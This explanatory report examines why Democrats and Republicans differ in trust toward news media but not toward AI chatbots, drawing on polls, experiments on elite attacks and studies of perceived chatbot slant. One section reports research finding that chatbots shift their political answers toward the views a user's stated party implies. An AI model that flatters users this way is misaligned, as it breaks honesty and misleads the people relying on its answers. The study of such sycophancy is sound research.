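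The largest party gap on AI is a fifth of the size of the gap on news. Republicans are slightly ahead on all three measures of trust and comfort, but none of these is clear evidence of a difference by itself. An average of the three that gives more weight to the more precise polls puts Republicans ahead by about 2 points, with a margin of error of about 3. The questions differ too much for that average to be more than a rough guide, but it is consistent with no gap or a small Republican lead, and not with a Democratic lead anywhere near the one for news.

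Each of these party figures comes from a single survey, so they can't show a trend. Pew found that overall trust in AI summaries rose by 5 points between 2025 and 2026. Each party, including people who lean toward it, makes up a little under half of adults, so if only one party's trust had changed, it would have risen by about 11 points. That would have opened a gap between the parties about half as large as the one for national news. An equal rise in both parties would have left the gap unchanged.

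Pollsters have tracked feelings about AI for longer, and on this measure the parties have converged. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025, the shares were almost identical, at 50% and 51%, according to a Pew analysis reposted in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of Democrats expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of Republicans. Democrats also had less confidence in AI companies and in the government's ability to regulate them.

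Social media is the closest parallel to AI among older sources. Republicans and Democrats trusted it equally in September 2025, but the gap between them had varied widely over the previous four years. If the gap in trust in AI is as changeable, a single measurement near zero is weak evidence of what it will be over the next few years.

### Why people who use chatbots may trust them more

People who have a good opinion of AI are more likely to use it. In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults whether they used chatbots for health and medical reasons, such as understanding lab results. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 60% of people who were more excited than concerned about AI did so, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. Almost all the users found the information at least somewhat helpful, including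 47% who found it extremely or very helpful.

Experience could produce this pattern if people try a chatbot, check a few answers, find them right and begin to rely on it. Mike Noble, whose firm conducted The Center Square's poll, said younger voters are more trusting because they have grown up with the technology and relied on it more.

The same pattern could appear if people who already trust chatbots are more likely to start using them, even if using them doesn't change anyone's trust. Suppose 300 of 1,000 people trust chatbots before trying one and 700 do not. Then 60% of the trusting group and 21% of the others start using chatbots, the rates Pew found among excited and concerned adults, and nobody's opinion changes afterward.

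| | Trust chatbots | Do not trust them | Share who trust them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 180 | 147 | 55% |
| Non-users | 120 | 553 | 18% |

Users are three times as likely as non-users to trust chatbots, yet using one has not changed anybody's trust. People who try a chatbot and give up on it would widen the difference further, since they become non-users with low opinions of chatbots. This may be one reason only 5% of people who used chatbots for health information found the information unhelpful.

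A third possibility is that something else increases both use and trust. Upper-income adults are more likely than lower-income adults to use chatbots (66% vs. 41%) and to trust AI summaries. They may have jobs in which AI works well, or more education and more confidence in checking its answers.

In AP-NORC's polls, the share of people who got information about the government from a chatbot at least daily has risen from 6% to 11% since 2024, and trust has risen too. More use could have raised trust, and more trust could have encouraged use. Chatbots also improved over those two years, which could have increased both use and trust.

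Some evidence suggests that using chatbots has only a limited effect on people's opinions of AI. Adults under 30 use chatbots more than any other age group, at 66%, but they are also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society, at 48%. They also notice the most errors in chatbot news. In the Change Research poll, 21% of voters under 35 planned to ask chatbots about candidates, compared with 8% of those over 65. But 31% of voters under 35 thought AI tools were at least as accurate as the candidates, only slightly more than the 28% of all voters. The link between use and trust was clearer among voters of color, 21% of whom planned to ask chatbots about candidates and 37% of whom thought AI was at least as accurate as the candidates.

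To separate these explanations, researchers could interview the same people before and after they start using a chatbot. Better still, they could pick people at random to use one for several months and compare their trust with that of people they did not pick.

The link between using chatbots and trusting them also affects how accurately polls measure trust. In September 2025, 59% of the 1,519 adults in Verasight's *2025 August AI Survey* (2025) had asked a chatbot a question in the past month. Five months later, Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots at all. Verasight recruits some of its panel through online targeting, which may bring in more people comfortable with technology, while Pew recruits from a random sample of addresses. A poll with too many chatbot users will probably overstate trust in chatbots, but the party gap it finds may be about right because Republicans and Democrats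 are equally likely to use them.

If experience with chatbots raises trust in them, equal use should raise trust by similar amounts in both parties as chatbots spread. A gap could still open if Democrats and Republicans have different experiences, for example because they ask about different subjects or use different products.

### News labeled as AI-made

People may trust an answer they requested from a chatbot and still object to finding that AI wrote a news article. *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* (Kennedy, 2025) reports on a Pew survey about how people react to learning that AI had a part in something. Reactions were more negative than positive in all seven situations, which included a speech, a painting, a song and a news article, though many people had no opinion either way. Someone who reacts negatively to an AI-written article may still think it is accurate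 but feel that a journalist should have written it.

In its 2026 poll, AP-NORC asked how likely people would be to consider information factual if various groups had verified it. Nine percent were extremely or very likely to do so if "an AI bot or agent" had verified it, compared with 17% for the media and 49% for scientists. Sixty-six percent were unlikely to accept AI's verification, and 42% were unlikely to accept the media's. Labeling a story as checked by AI would therefore probably reassure few readers.

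Suspicion of AI-generated images may also be reducing trust in real ones. In 2020, 34% of adults were extremely or very likely to consider something factual if they had seen a photograph or video of it, and 18% were unlikely to. By 2026, the first share had fallen to 29% and the second had risen to 26%. AP-NORC did not ask why, and people may also have been thinking of older tricks, such as misleading edits.

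These surveys ask people to imagine a label. An experiment can measure a label's effect directly by showing the same article to two randomly assigned groups, telling only one that AI wrote it, and comparing how much each group believes it. To find out whether labels affect Democrats' and Republicans' trust differently, researchers would have to compare the loss of trust in each party.

The survey results above give some reason to expect an AI label to reduce trust more among Democrats than among Republicans. In 2025, Democrats rated AI summaries well below national news, while Republicans rated them above it. If people judge labeled articles as they judge other AI output, Democrats would trust them less than ordinary articles, and Republicans might trust them slightly more. The party gap in trust would then be smaller for labeled articles than for other news, even if the label lowered trust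 overall.

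## Attacks on the source by political leaders

Few people can check for themselves whether a newspaper or chatbot is fair across thousands of stories or answers, so many rely on the judgment of someone they already trust. Political scientists call it an elite cue when a politician or other prominent figure signals to supporters what they should think of something.

An attack on a source may work in four steps. First, a leader calls the source biased. Supporters then hear the charge repeatedly, from the leader and from commentators on the same side. They begin to discount information from the source. Eventually, even accurate information from it no longer corrects their mistaken beliefs.

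Leaders can benefit from attacking the press. Jonathan Ladd, a political scientist at Georgetown University, explained why in *Why Don't People Trust the Media Anymore?* (2012). As the parties moved further apart, elections came to matter more to each side. Cable television and the internet gave people friendlier outlets, so leaders could tell supporters to ignore the mainstream press without leaving them short of news. In an interview excerpted by The American Prospect (2011), Ladd compared the strategy to inoculating supporters against information. According to the Media Law Resource Center, Trump told the journalist Lesley Stahl that he attacked the media's credibility to deal with the criticism he expected from it.

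Ladd also found evidence that distrust of the media makes people's beliefs more partisan. In *Why It Matters that People Distrust the Media* (2012), he looked at what Americans believed about the economy, unemployment and inflation in 2004, when George W. Bush was president. Their answers differed more by party if they distrusted the media. A 2000 survey about changes under Bill Clinton showed the same pattern on every subject except crime. The pattern could arise because strong partisans are more likely to distrust the media, but Ladd also used an experiment and repeated interviews with the same people, and he concluded that distrust itself was a cause.

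### Complaints of bias or biased coverage?

Republicans may instead have lost trust because coverage was unfair to them. After the 1992 election, some supporters of George H. W. Bush and Ross Perot complained that the press had favored Clinton, and some journalists thought their colleagues had dropped objectivity late in the campaign, according to American Journalism Review. *Being the New York Times* reports a Democratic lean in the subjects the newspaper covered during presidential campaigns. When the president was a Republican, the Times gave more attention to issues such as civil rights and health care, which usually favor Democrats. But after 1960 its coverage was more even-handed, because it also gave more attention to defense, usually a Republican issue, when the president was a Democrat.

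*Elite Cues and Media Bias in Presidential Campaigns* (Watts, Domke and colleagues, 1999) tested whether news coverage or complaints about bias drove the public's belief in liberal media bias. If coverage drove that belief, it should have grown when coverage became more favorable to Democrats, whereas if complaints drove it, it should have grown when complaints became more common, whatever the coverage was like. For the elections of 1988, 1992 and 1996, the study compared polls on media bias with how favorably the news treated each candidate and how often it carried claims of bias.

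Public belief that the news had a liberal bias rose as claims of liberal bias became more common, and was unrelated to how the news treated the candidates. Most of the claims came from conservatives, and the public heard many of them through news stories about whether the news was biased. Domke and colleagues (1999) concluded in *The politics of conservative elites and the "liberal media" argument* that the complaints were at least partly strategic, because they appeared more often when coverage of Republican candidates was relatively favorable. If unfair coverage had provoked the complaints, one would expect the opposite.

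Three elections are a small sample, and other things changed between them. Ladd also tested the question with an experiment, described in *Checking facts and fighting back* (Pingree, Watson and colleagues, 2018). Politicians' criticism of the media lowered people's trust in it, while the favorability of the coverage to either party had no effect. Talk radio listeners hear a lot of criticism of the media and tend to distrust it, but people who distrust the media may also seek out talk radio. The link is strongest among Republicans who spend more time driving. Distrust of the media is unlikely to affect how much people drive, so this suggests that listening itself lowers trust.

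*Undermining the Fourth Estate* (2025) used computer analysis of 10.7 million speeches in Congress to track how politicians talk about the media. Politicians in both parties became more critical between the 1960s and the 1990s, and then the parties diverged. Republicans are now more negative than at any time since 1939. More criticism from a party's politicians predicted a later decline in its voters' opinion of journalists, even after controlling for changes in newspapers' editorial bias. This long history fits Gallup's data, in which about half of the fall in Republican trust came before Trump's 2016 campaign.

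These findings do not prove that coverage was fair. Watts and colleagues looked at changes over time, so they could not detect a constant lean. Politicians may have drawn attention to a real, long-standing lean, in which case their complaints would explain when opinion changed, but the lean would still be part of the reason. Tabloid-style coverage can also lower trust in the media, as it did in Ladd's experiments, and this may help explain why Democrats lost some trust too.

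### Experiments since 2016

Several experiments on Trump's attacks found little effect. Nyhan (2017), in *“You’re Fake News!” The Poynter Media Trust Survey*, described a study with Andy Guess and Jason Reifler in which anti-media messages, including a Trump attack on "fake news", had limited effects on attitudes to the press. The study also found a wide divide between Republicans and Democrats, especially among people who knew a lot about politics. Tamul, Ivory, Hotter and colleagues found no direct effect of Trump's "fake news" tweets in one experiment. In another, people who read more of the tweets found a news story about hurricane victims more credible. But an experiment described in *Cutting out the middleman?* (2026) found that talk of fake news by prominent figures lowered trust in the media and made people worse at recognizing real news.

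One reason for the weak results may be pretreatment. *Learning More from Political Communication Experiments* (Druckman and Leeper, 2012) uses this term for events before an experiment that affect its results. Suppose repeated attacks have already cut trust among Republicans from 50% to 15%, and one more makes no difference. A researcher who shows another attack to half of them will find 15% trust in both halves, even though attacks caused the whole decline. In a 2019 experiment, Trump's tweets did not further weaken Republicans' commitment to democracy. Researchers quoted by PsyPost gave a similar explanation, that the effect was already "priced in".

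Pretreatment could explain away almost any failed experiment, but researchers can test it. If it is the reason attacks have little effect, they should do more damage to sources that politicians have rarely criticized. Archer and Peterson (2025), in *The Fragility of the Local News Trust Advantage*, tested attacks on local newspapers. They first checked how members of Congress had discussed the media in email newsletters from 2009 to 2022. Republicans attacked the media in 19% of their mentions of it and Democrats in 3%, but almost none of these attacks targeted local news.

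The researchers then showed 3,653 people a press release attributed to a Republican politician in their state. Half read an appeal to register to vote. The others read an attack accusing a large newspaper in the state of biased coverage, of ignoring important issues and of endorsing bad candidates. In Wisconsin, for example, the attack was attributed to Senator Ron Johnson and the target was the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel*. The researchers wrote the attacks, basing them on real ones.

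Republicans' opinion of the newspaper fell by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 among Democrats and independents. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) On a scale from cold to warm feelings, the average rating of the newspaper fell from 56 to 49, about the same as CNN's. The gap between Democrats' and Republicans' ratings doubled from 13 points to 26, close to the 31-point gap for CNN. People who knew the newspaper well also lost trust, but less than others did.

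This is strong evidence that a single attack from a politician can open a party gap. The researchers asked for opinions right after the attack, so their results don't show whether the gap lasted. The attack had less effect on what people planned to read. Republicans' interest in using the newspaper fell by 0.2 standard deviations, and other people's did not change.

Trump's attacks on Fox News also changed opinions of the channel more easily than viewing habits. *The Effects of Elite Attacks on Copartisan Media* (Archer, 2023) found that Republicans who read the attacks thought the channel was less conservative and more critical of Trump. But they became less willing to watch it only when he also recommended a rival, One America News Network. *How did Trump's tweets really affect Fox News?* (Dolan, 2023) reports that Democrats became more willing to watch Fox News after reading Trump's criticism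 in the first of the two experiments (2,479 people), but not in the second (3,010 people).

An attack may therefore widen a party gap by lowering trust among the leader's supporters and sometimes raising it among opponents. Democratic trust in the media rose sharply in Gallup's polls after Trump took office in 2017. In *Restoring trust in truth-seekers*, Pingree, Santia and colleagues (2021) suggest instead that overall trust recovered in those years because journalists had begun to defend themselves. They paid 1,391 people to use a news website for 12 days and gave half of them access to articles defending journalism and the justice system. Trust in mainstream news was slightly higher in that group, at 3.46 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.37 in the other half. However, the effect was strongest among Republicans and independents, while the recovery in Gallup's polls came mostly from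 Democrats.

Attacks can't explain every change in trust. In July 2026, Trump was still mocking the *New York Times* and a CNN reporter at a White House Correspondents' Association dinner, according to The Conversation's *Comparing Nixon’s Attacks On The Press To Trump’s*. Two months later, Gallup found that Republican trust in the media had risen 14 points in a year. If the attacks were still lowering trust, something else raised it by more.

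### Attacks on AI from the right and the left

Politicians have begun to attack chatbots too. Trump has often called AI "woke", meaning socially progressive, and in July 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, blamed "woke" training data for left-wing bias in AI and called in 2023 for a "TruthGPT". DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) describe these complaints in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Google's Gemini gave conservatives a vivid example when it produced historically inaccurate images of America's founders and of Nazis, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*

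Some critics extend the old complaint of bias in the news to AI. David Bozell, president of the conservative Media Research Center, told Fox News that chatbots were "the next phase of media bias". His group objects that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rely heavily on left-leaning news outlets, though it gave Grok some credit for showing its sources. Google replied that it designs Gemini to be neutral. Republicans who already distrust those outlets may easily accept the group's criticism, since they can do so without changing their opinion of AI itself.

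On the left, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez warned in 2019 that computer systems would automate human bias, and researchers have since found racial and gender bias in AI-written news. Left-wing organizers have promoted QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. DiGiuseppe and Robison link the campaign to political donations by AI companies and their executives.

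Democrats may be less likely than Republicans to hear that they should disbelieve a chatbot's answers about politics. The "woke AI" charge is that chatbots' answers are slanted against Republicans. QuitGPT is mainly a protest against a company's conduct, and someone could cancel a subscription while still believing ChatGPT's answers. People who complain about racial and gender bias are criticizing the answers, but not for favoring Republicans.

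### Testing a warning about ChatGPT

DiGiuseppe and Robison tested whether claims of political bias make ChatGPT less persuasive. In December 2025 and January 2026, they asked Americans recruited online about six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. Examples include that tax cuts pay for themselves, that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing and that each immigrant who takes a job leaves one fewer for citizens. The 2,144 people in the analysis each held at least one of the six beliefs. The researchers picked one for each person to discuss with ChatGPT and measured how strongly the person agreed with it, from 0 to 4, before and after the conversation.

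Each conversation lasted three rounds. The researchers instructed the model, GPT-4.1, to persuade the person to accept the economists' view and not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, they randomly assigned people to four groups.

| Group | What people saw first | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | A waiting screen | 1.20 points |
| General caution | A note that AI can be biased, though companies try to correct this | No clear difference from no warning |
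| Party warning | A warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party | 0.93 points |
| Strong party warning | A similar warning, plus a photo and facts linking OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to the other party | 0.86 points |

The strong warning for Republicans mentioned Altman's donation to help reelect Joe Biden and showed him with Nancy Pelosi. The one for Democrats mentioned his donation to Trump's inaugural fund and showed him with Trump. The facts and photos were real.

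The strong warning cut persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The weaker one cut it by 23%, so the strong warning's details about Altman added little. The general caution that AI can be wrong had no detectable effect, which suggests that the other warnings worked because they implied bias toward the other party.

The strong warning also reduced the share of people who completely gave up the mistaken belief, from 34.4% to 22.1%. But ChatGPT kept most of its influence. Even people who had just read that it was biased against their party moved 0.86 points toward the economists' view.

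The researchers had considered two ways a warning might work. People might stop paying attention and write less, or they might resist by dismissing the evidence or arguing against it. To find out, they used another AI model to compare transcripts two at a time and judge which person was more argumentative. They paired each transcript with 15 others chosen at random, so each appeared in about 30 comparisons, and converted the results to scores with a Bradley–Terry model. In this model, if two people have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that the first is judged more argumentative is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). They scored dismissiveness the same way.

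People who saw the strong warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of losing interest or becoming more dismissive. This changes the third step of the process, because people may discount a source, at least in a conversation, by actively looking for reasons it is wrong. Newspaper readers can do that too, but a chatbot can reply to their objections, which may be one reason the conversations still changed so many minds.

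### Did the warning affect one party more?

The effect was slightly larger among Democrats, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The effect also did not clearly depend on how strongly people identified with their party or how much they had trusted AI beforehand. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party, but after a warning the parties no longer clearly differed.

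The experiment was not large enough to show that the parties react equally. The strong warning's effect on people's final beliefs was 0.22 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.056. If each party made up half the sample, the standard error for the difference between the parties would be about twice as large, or 0.11. The margin of error would then be about as large as the effect itself, so the experiment could have missed a considerable difference in how susceptible the parties are.

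### From a single warning to a lasting gap

The warning reduced trust less than it reduced persuasion. General trust in AI chatbots fell by 0.10 standard deviations, and people's willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions fell by 0.20.

By a rough calculation, a fall in trust of 0.10 standard deviations in one party would open a gap of only about 4 points between the parties. This assumes that half the people in each party trust chatbots to begin with, that levels of trust follow a bell curve, and that only one party hears the warning. The share of that party who trust chatbots would then fall to about 46%. A gap of 25 points, like the one Pew found for national news in 2025, would require a fall of about 0.67 standard deviations, nearly seven times as large. It is not known whether repeated warnings would add up to that, or whether each would have less effect than the one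 before.

An attack by a politician might have more effect than the warnings in the experiment, which were not attributed to anyone. In Archer and Peterson's study, an attack by a named Republican lowered Republicans' opinion of a newspaper by 0.8 standard deviations. But Archer and Peterson asked about the newspaper immediately after the attack, while DiGiuseppe and Robison asked about chatbots after people had spent three rounds talking to one. A useful conversation could have offset some of the warnings' effect.

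DiGiuseppe and Robison showed people one warning and measured its effects on the same occasion, so they could not tell how long the effects would last. They used economic topics, on which some people may care more about the evidence than about their party's position. Abortion or immigration enforcement might provoke more resistance. GPT-4.1 is also far behind the models that people use in late 2026. A more capable chatbot might overcome people's objections more easily, or its persuasiveness might give them another reason to be wary.

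The experiment also gave members of each party a warning designed for them, which would tend to lower trust on both sides. A lasting gap would be more likely if one party's leaders attacked chatbots for years and the other's did not, as happened with the news. Polls show little sign of such a gap so far. Musk had complained about "woke" AI for more than two years by August 2025, when Pew found no clear party gap in trust in AI search summaries.

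The complaints may not have reached many people yet. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most people who saw no warning had no strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics. Attacks could therefore change opinions of chatbots more than opinions of CNN, which most partisans formed long ago. To find out whether the effects last, researchers could show people repeated attacks from named leaders of their own party over several months, then ask for their opinions again months after the attacks stop.

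## Slant that users see in news and in chatbot answers

Perceived slant, the political lean that people see in a text, can differ from the lean that researchers measure. One reason is the hostile media effect, the tendency of partisans on both sides to see the same coverage as biased against them.

### Two views of the same broadcasts

The classic demonstration used television news about a massacre in Beirut. In September 1982, Christian militiamen killed civilians in two refugee camps shortly after Israeli troops moved into West Beirut, and people disagreed fiercely about how much responsibility Israel bore. Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985), in *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, showed 144 Stanford students the same six news segments, a total of 36 minutes of network coverage. Of the students, 68 were pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab and 49 had mixed or neutral views. They usually watched in small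 groups that included people from both sides.

| Question | Pro-Israeli students | Pro-Arab students |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel, from 1 (strongly biased against) to 9 (strongly biased in favor) | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 37% |

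On the first question, 5 meant fair and impartial, so each side thought the programs favored the other side. Each side also assumed the editors personally disagreed with it.

The researchers had two explanations. The first is that partisans disagree about what fair coverage is. Someone who believes the facts overwhelmingly support one side will think a balanced report is unfair to that side. The second is that partisans notice or remember different things, as the students' estimates of favorable and unfavorable references suggest. The two groups still disagreed about fairness after the researchers adjusted for differences in recall, so both explanations seem partly right.

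In both groups, students who considered themselves well informed about the conflict saw more bias against their side, with correlations of 0.31 among pro-Israeli students and 0.41 among pro-Arab students. These students also tended to be more emotionally involved, so it is hard to tell how much knowledge itself mattered.

People do not always see news coverage as biased against their side. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, Vallone and colleagues asked 160 registered voters about campaign coverage, and 66% said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favoritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. But when the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles after the election, they found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either candidate. The effect may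 therefore be weak for most of what people ask chatbots, and strongest on subjects such as abortion or immigration.

### When the coverage leans too

The hostile media effect cannot by itself produce a gap in trust between the parties. If Democrats and Republicans saw equal amounts of bias in opposite directions, both would have the same reason to distrust the news.

A real lean in the coverage could make the effect stronger for one party than the other. *Being the New York Times* found a Democratic lean in the subjects that newspaper covered during some presidential campaigns. Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, notes in *AI's Political Architecture* that it is disputed whether the national media as a whole lean left. Even without a lean in the coverage, Republicans could come to see more bias because their leaders complain about it more. Eveland and Shah (2003) suggested that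 conversations with like-minded people may also reinforce Republicans' belief in liberal bias.

A lean and the hostile media effect can exist together. Suppose partisanship shifts each party's view two points on some scale toward seeing bias against itself. The table shows what each party would see at different levels of average perceived lean.

| Average perceived lean | Republicans see | Democrats see |
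|---|---|---|
| None | 2 points left | 2 points right |
| 1 point left | 3 points left | 1 point right |
| 3 points left | 5 points left | 1 point left |

In the middle row, the coverage leans slightly left on average, but Democrats believe it favors Republicans. Republicans see three times as much bias and would probably trust the coverage less. When the lean is stronger, as in the last row, even Democrats see it.

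In the Beirut experiment, the two sides' ratings averaged 4.8, close to the "fair" score of 5, and each side was 1.9 points from that average. This does not prove the coverage was fair, because the average also depends on how strongly each group felt. The neutral students answered more like the pro-Israeli students on every question, although the better-informed neutral students were about midway between the two sides.

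### A lean that both parties see

Americans' ratings of chatbots' political answers resemble the last row of the table. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 models from eight companies 30 questions on subjects such as the death penalty, school vouchers and transgender rights. They then asked Americans to compare the slant of different models' answers. In total, 10,007 people made 180,126 evaluations without seeing the models' names, according to *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (Polarization Research Lab, 2025).

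On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left lean in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in those of seven. The perceived lean was strongest for OpenAI, at four times Google's, followed by Elon Musk's xAI. On average, the ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

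One question was whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba produced an answer in favor of abolition, on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer did not mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. A Google model instructed to be neutral produced an answer that gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that states remain divided.

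The researchers repeated the exercise with newer models in late summer 2025. Hall reports that raters saw a noticeable left lean in all the major models except Gemini, and the strongest in Grok. Republicans again saw more of a lean than Democrats did, but Democrats also saw a lean in three of the five models.

The hostile media effect would lead Democrats to see a bias against them, but here they mostly saw one in their favor. Partisanship affected how much slant people saw, but for most models it did not reverse the direction. This makes it harder to dismiss Republican complaints about chatbots as mere partisanship. The results do not show that the answers were inaccurate, because most of the questions were about values and had no correct answer. They also do not show how people would rate a chatbot's help with nonpolitical tasks, such as filling out a tax form or following a recipe.

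If a visible left lean reduces trust, it should do so more among Republicans, and the party gap in trust should be in the same direction for AI as for news. The quality ratings in Hall's study support this. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers without a slant highest, but Democrats rated left-leaning answers higher than Republicans did.

Polls have not found such a gap, and if anything they put Republicans slightly ahead. One possible reason is that many people judge AI mainly on nonpolitical subjects. In Hall's study, everyone rated answers to political questions, even if they would never ask a chatbot about politics.

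### The Washington Post test

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* tested newer models using questions from the study by Westwood and his colleagues (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). A reporter, rather than the public, assessed the answers, checking whether each contained a left-leaning argument, a right-leaning argument or both. The models had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level and without personalization. The newspaper asked each question five times to check for consistency.

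OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. It favored single-payer health care, higher taxes on the wealthy and electing the president by popular vote. DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

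Conservative branding made less difference than one might expect. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it gave purely left-leaning answers more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, from the right-wing social media site Gab, gave left-leaning answers 12 times as often as right-leaning ones, although Gab advertises its "conservative principles".

OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings, and Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's few one-sided answers. Anthropic objected that most people do not use Claude this way and that the model usually has more space for context.

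*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, tested how much the results depended on the *Post*'s method. It repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions step by step. The last step also dropped questions on which one party's supposed position had little support among its own voters, such as whether the United States should conquer new territory.

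| Test | GPT-5.5, only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8, only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* result | 80% | 43% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No special instructions, mainstream questions only | 16% | 0% |

A short answer leaves little room for a second argument. Another of the *Post*'s instructions told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The author suspects that the word "essay" made them more likely to argue for one side, though the evidence for this is weak.

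Checking whether a model mentions both sides is also an imperfect test of neutrality, because a model can describe both and still recommend the left-leaning policy every time. When the author had two other AI models look for any preference, they found at least some leftward preference in 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 30% of Claude's, though most of the lean in GPT-5.5's answers was moderate. The *Post*'s 80% therefore overstates how one-sided ChatGPT is in ordinary use, but the lean remains under better conditions.

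Some answers may also seem left-leaning because they follow expert opinion. The LessWrong post gives climate change, vaccines and tariffs as examples, and argues that training leads models to give more weight to sources such as scientific journals and mainstream journalism. A Republican who thinks the experts are wrong would see bias in an accurate summary of the experts' views, much as the Beirut students saw bias in coverage that didn't match their understanding of the facts.

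Giving both sides equal space also has problems. For example, Gemini offered arguments for military conquest. Many scholars think complete neutrality is impossible, because a middle position tends to benefit whichever side is already stronger.

### Answers that change with the asker

Unlike viewers of the same broadcast, two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models tell people what they seem to want to hear. They gave survey questions to six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the models' answers with those of Democrats and Republicans in Pew's surveys. For 500 questions on which the parties differed most, the researchers varied only what the asker said about himself.

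| What the asker said | Share of questions on which the model was closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican" | 14–43% |

A one-sentence statement from a Republican moved every model from the Democratic side to the Republican side. A statement from a Democrat had much less effect, partly because the models were already close to the Democratic answers. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked what an unidentified user wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic answer 75% of the time. In a separate test, the models usually guessed that such a user was a researcher, pollster or academic.

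When researchers test a model with a single standard prompt, its answers may therefore reflect what it infers about them as well as its own tendencies. This is a reason for caution about political quizzes, including those Brookings gave to seven chatbots. Grok was the only one of the seven whose answers had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

This flexibility could keep a party gap from forming. A conservative who mentions his politics may get answers he considers fair, even from a model that leans left by default. But most people probably don't mention their party before asking a question, and the study did not test whether models infer it from earlier conversations. Some users might also trust a chatbot less if they learned that it gave their political opponents different answers.

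### The belief that machines have no politics

Someone who looks for bias in a newspaper article may not look for it in a computer's answer, because reporters have opinions and a machine seems to have no reason to take sides. Communication researchers call the assumption that machines are impartial the machine heuristic. In an experiment before ChatGPT existed, Cloudy and colleagues (2021) found that people saw less hostile bias in news when they believed it came from AI.

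If this belief is common, it should increase trust in AI most among people who think human journalists are biased against them. In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to think so. The belief could therefore offset the effect of a visible left lean in chatbot answers and help explain why the party gap in trust in AI is close to zero.

More recent evidence suggests that few people firmly believe AI is neutral. Westwood, discussing a March 2026 survey by his Polarization Research Lab, told Schaul that neither party's supporters trust AI to be neutral. People who rated anonymous models for Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also readily saw a slant in the answers, so any presumption of neutrality seems to fade once an answer takes a side.

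But people who do not call AI neutral may not have thought much about which way it leans. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, most people who saw no warning had no strong view of ChatGPT's politics. The researchers suggest that chatbots may persuade people partly because they seem neutral, which would explain why their warnings of party bias made ChatGPT less persuasive.

None of this directly repeats the 2021 experiment with current chatbots. A new test could show Democrats and Republicans the same political text, credited to either a journalist or a chatbot, and compare how much slant they see. The belief that machines are neutral may have weakened since 2021, because people have read many chatbot answers and heard complaints about "woke AI".

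### Distrust that comes with the sources

Chatbots often search the web and cite the pages they find, so people who distrust those pages have a reason to distrust the answer. The Media Research Center's complaint about left-leaning sources can therefore persuade even a Republican who sees nothing wrong with an answer's wording.

Some of the sources are less obviously partisan, such as websites that look like local newspapers but belong to political networks. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested seven chatbots with election questions related to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. In September 2026 it reported that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Only one answer identified a site as partisan.

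| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 54.2% |
| Claude | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 37.5% |
| Grok | 29.2% |

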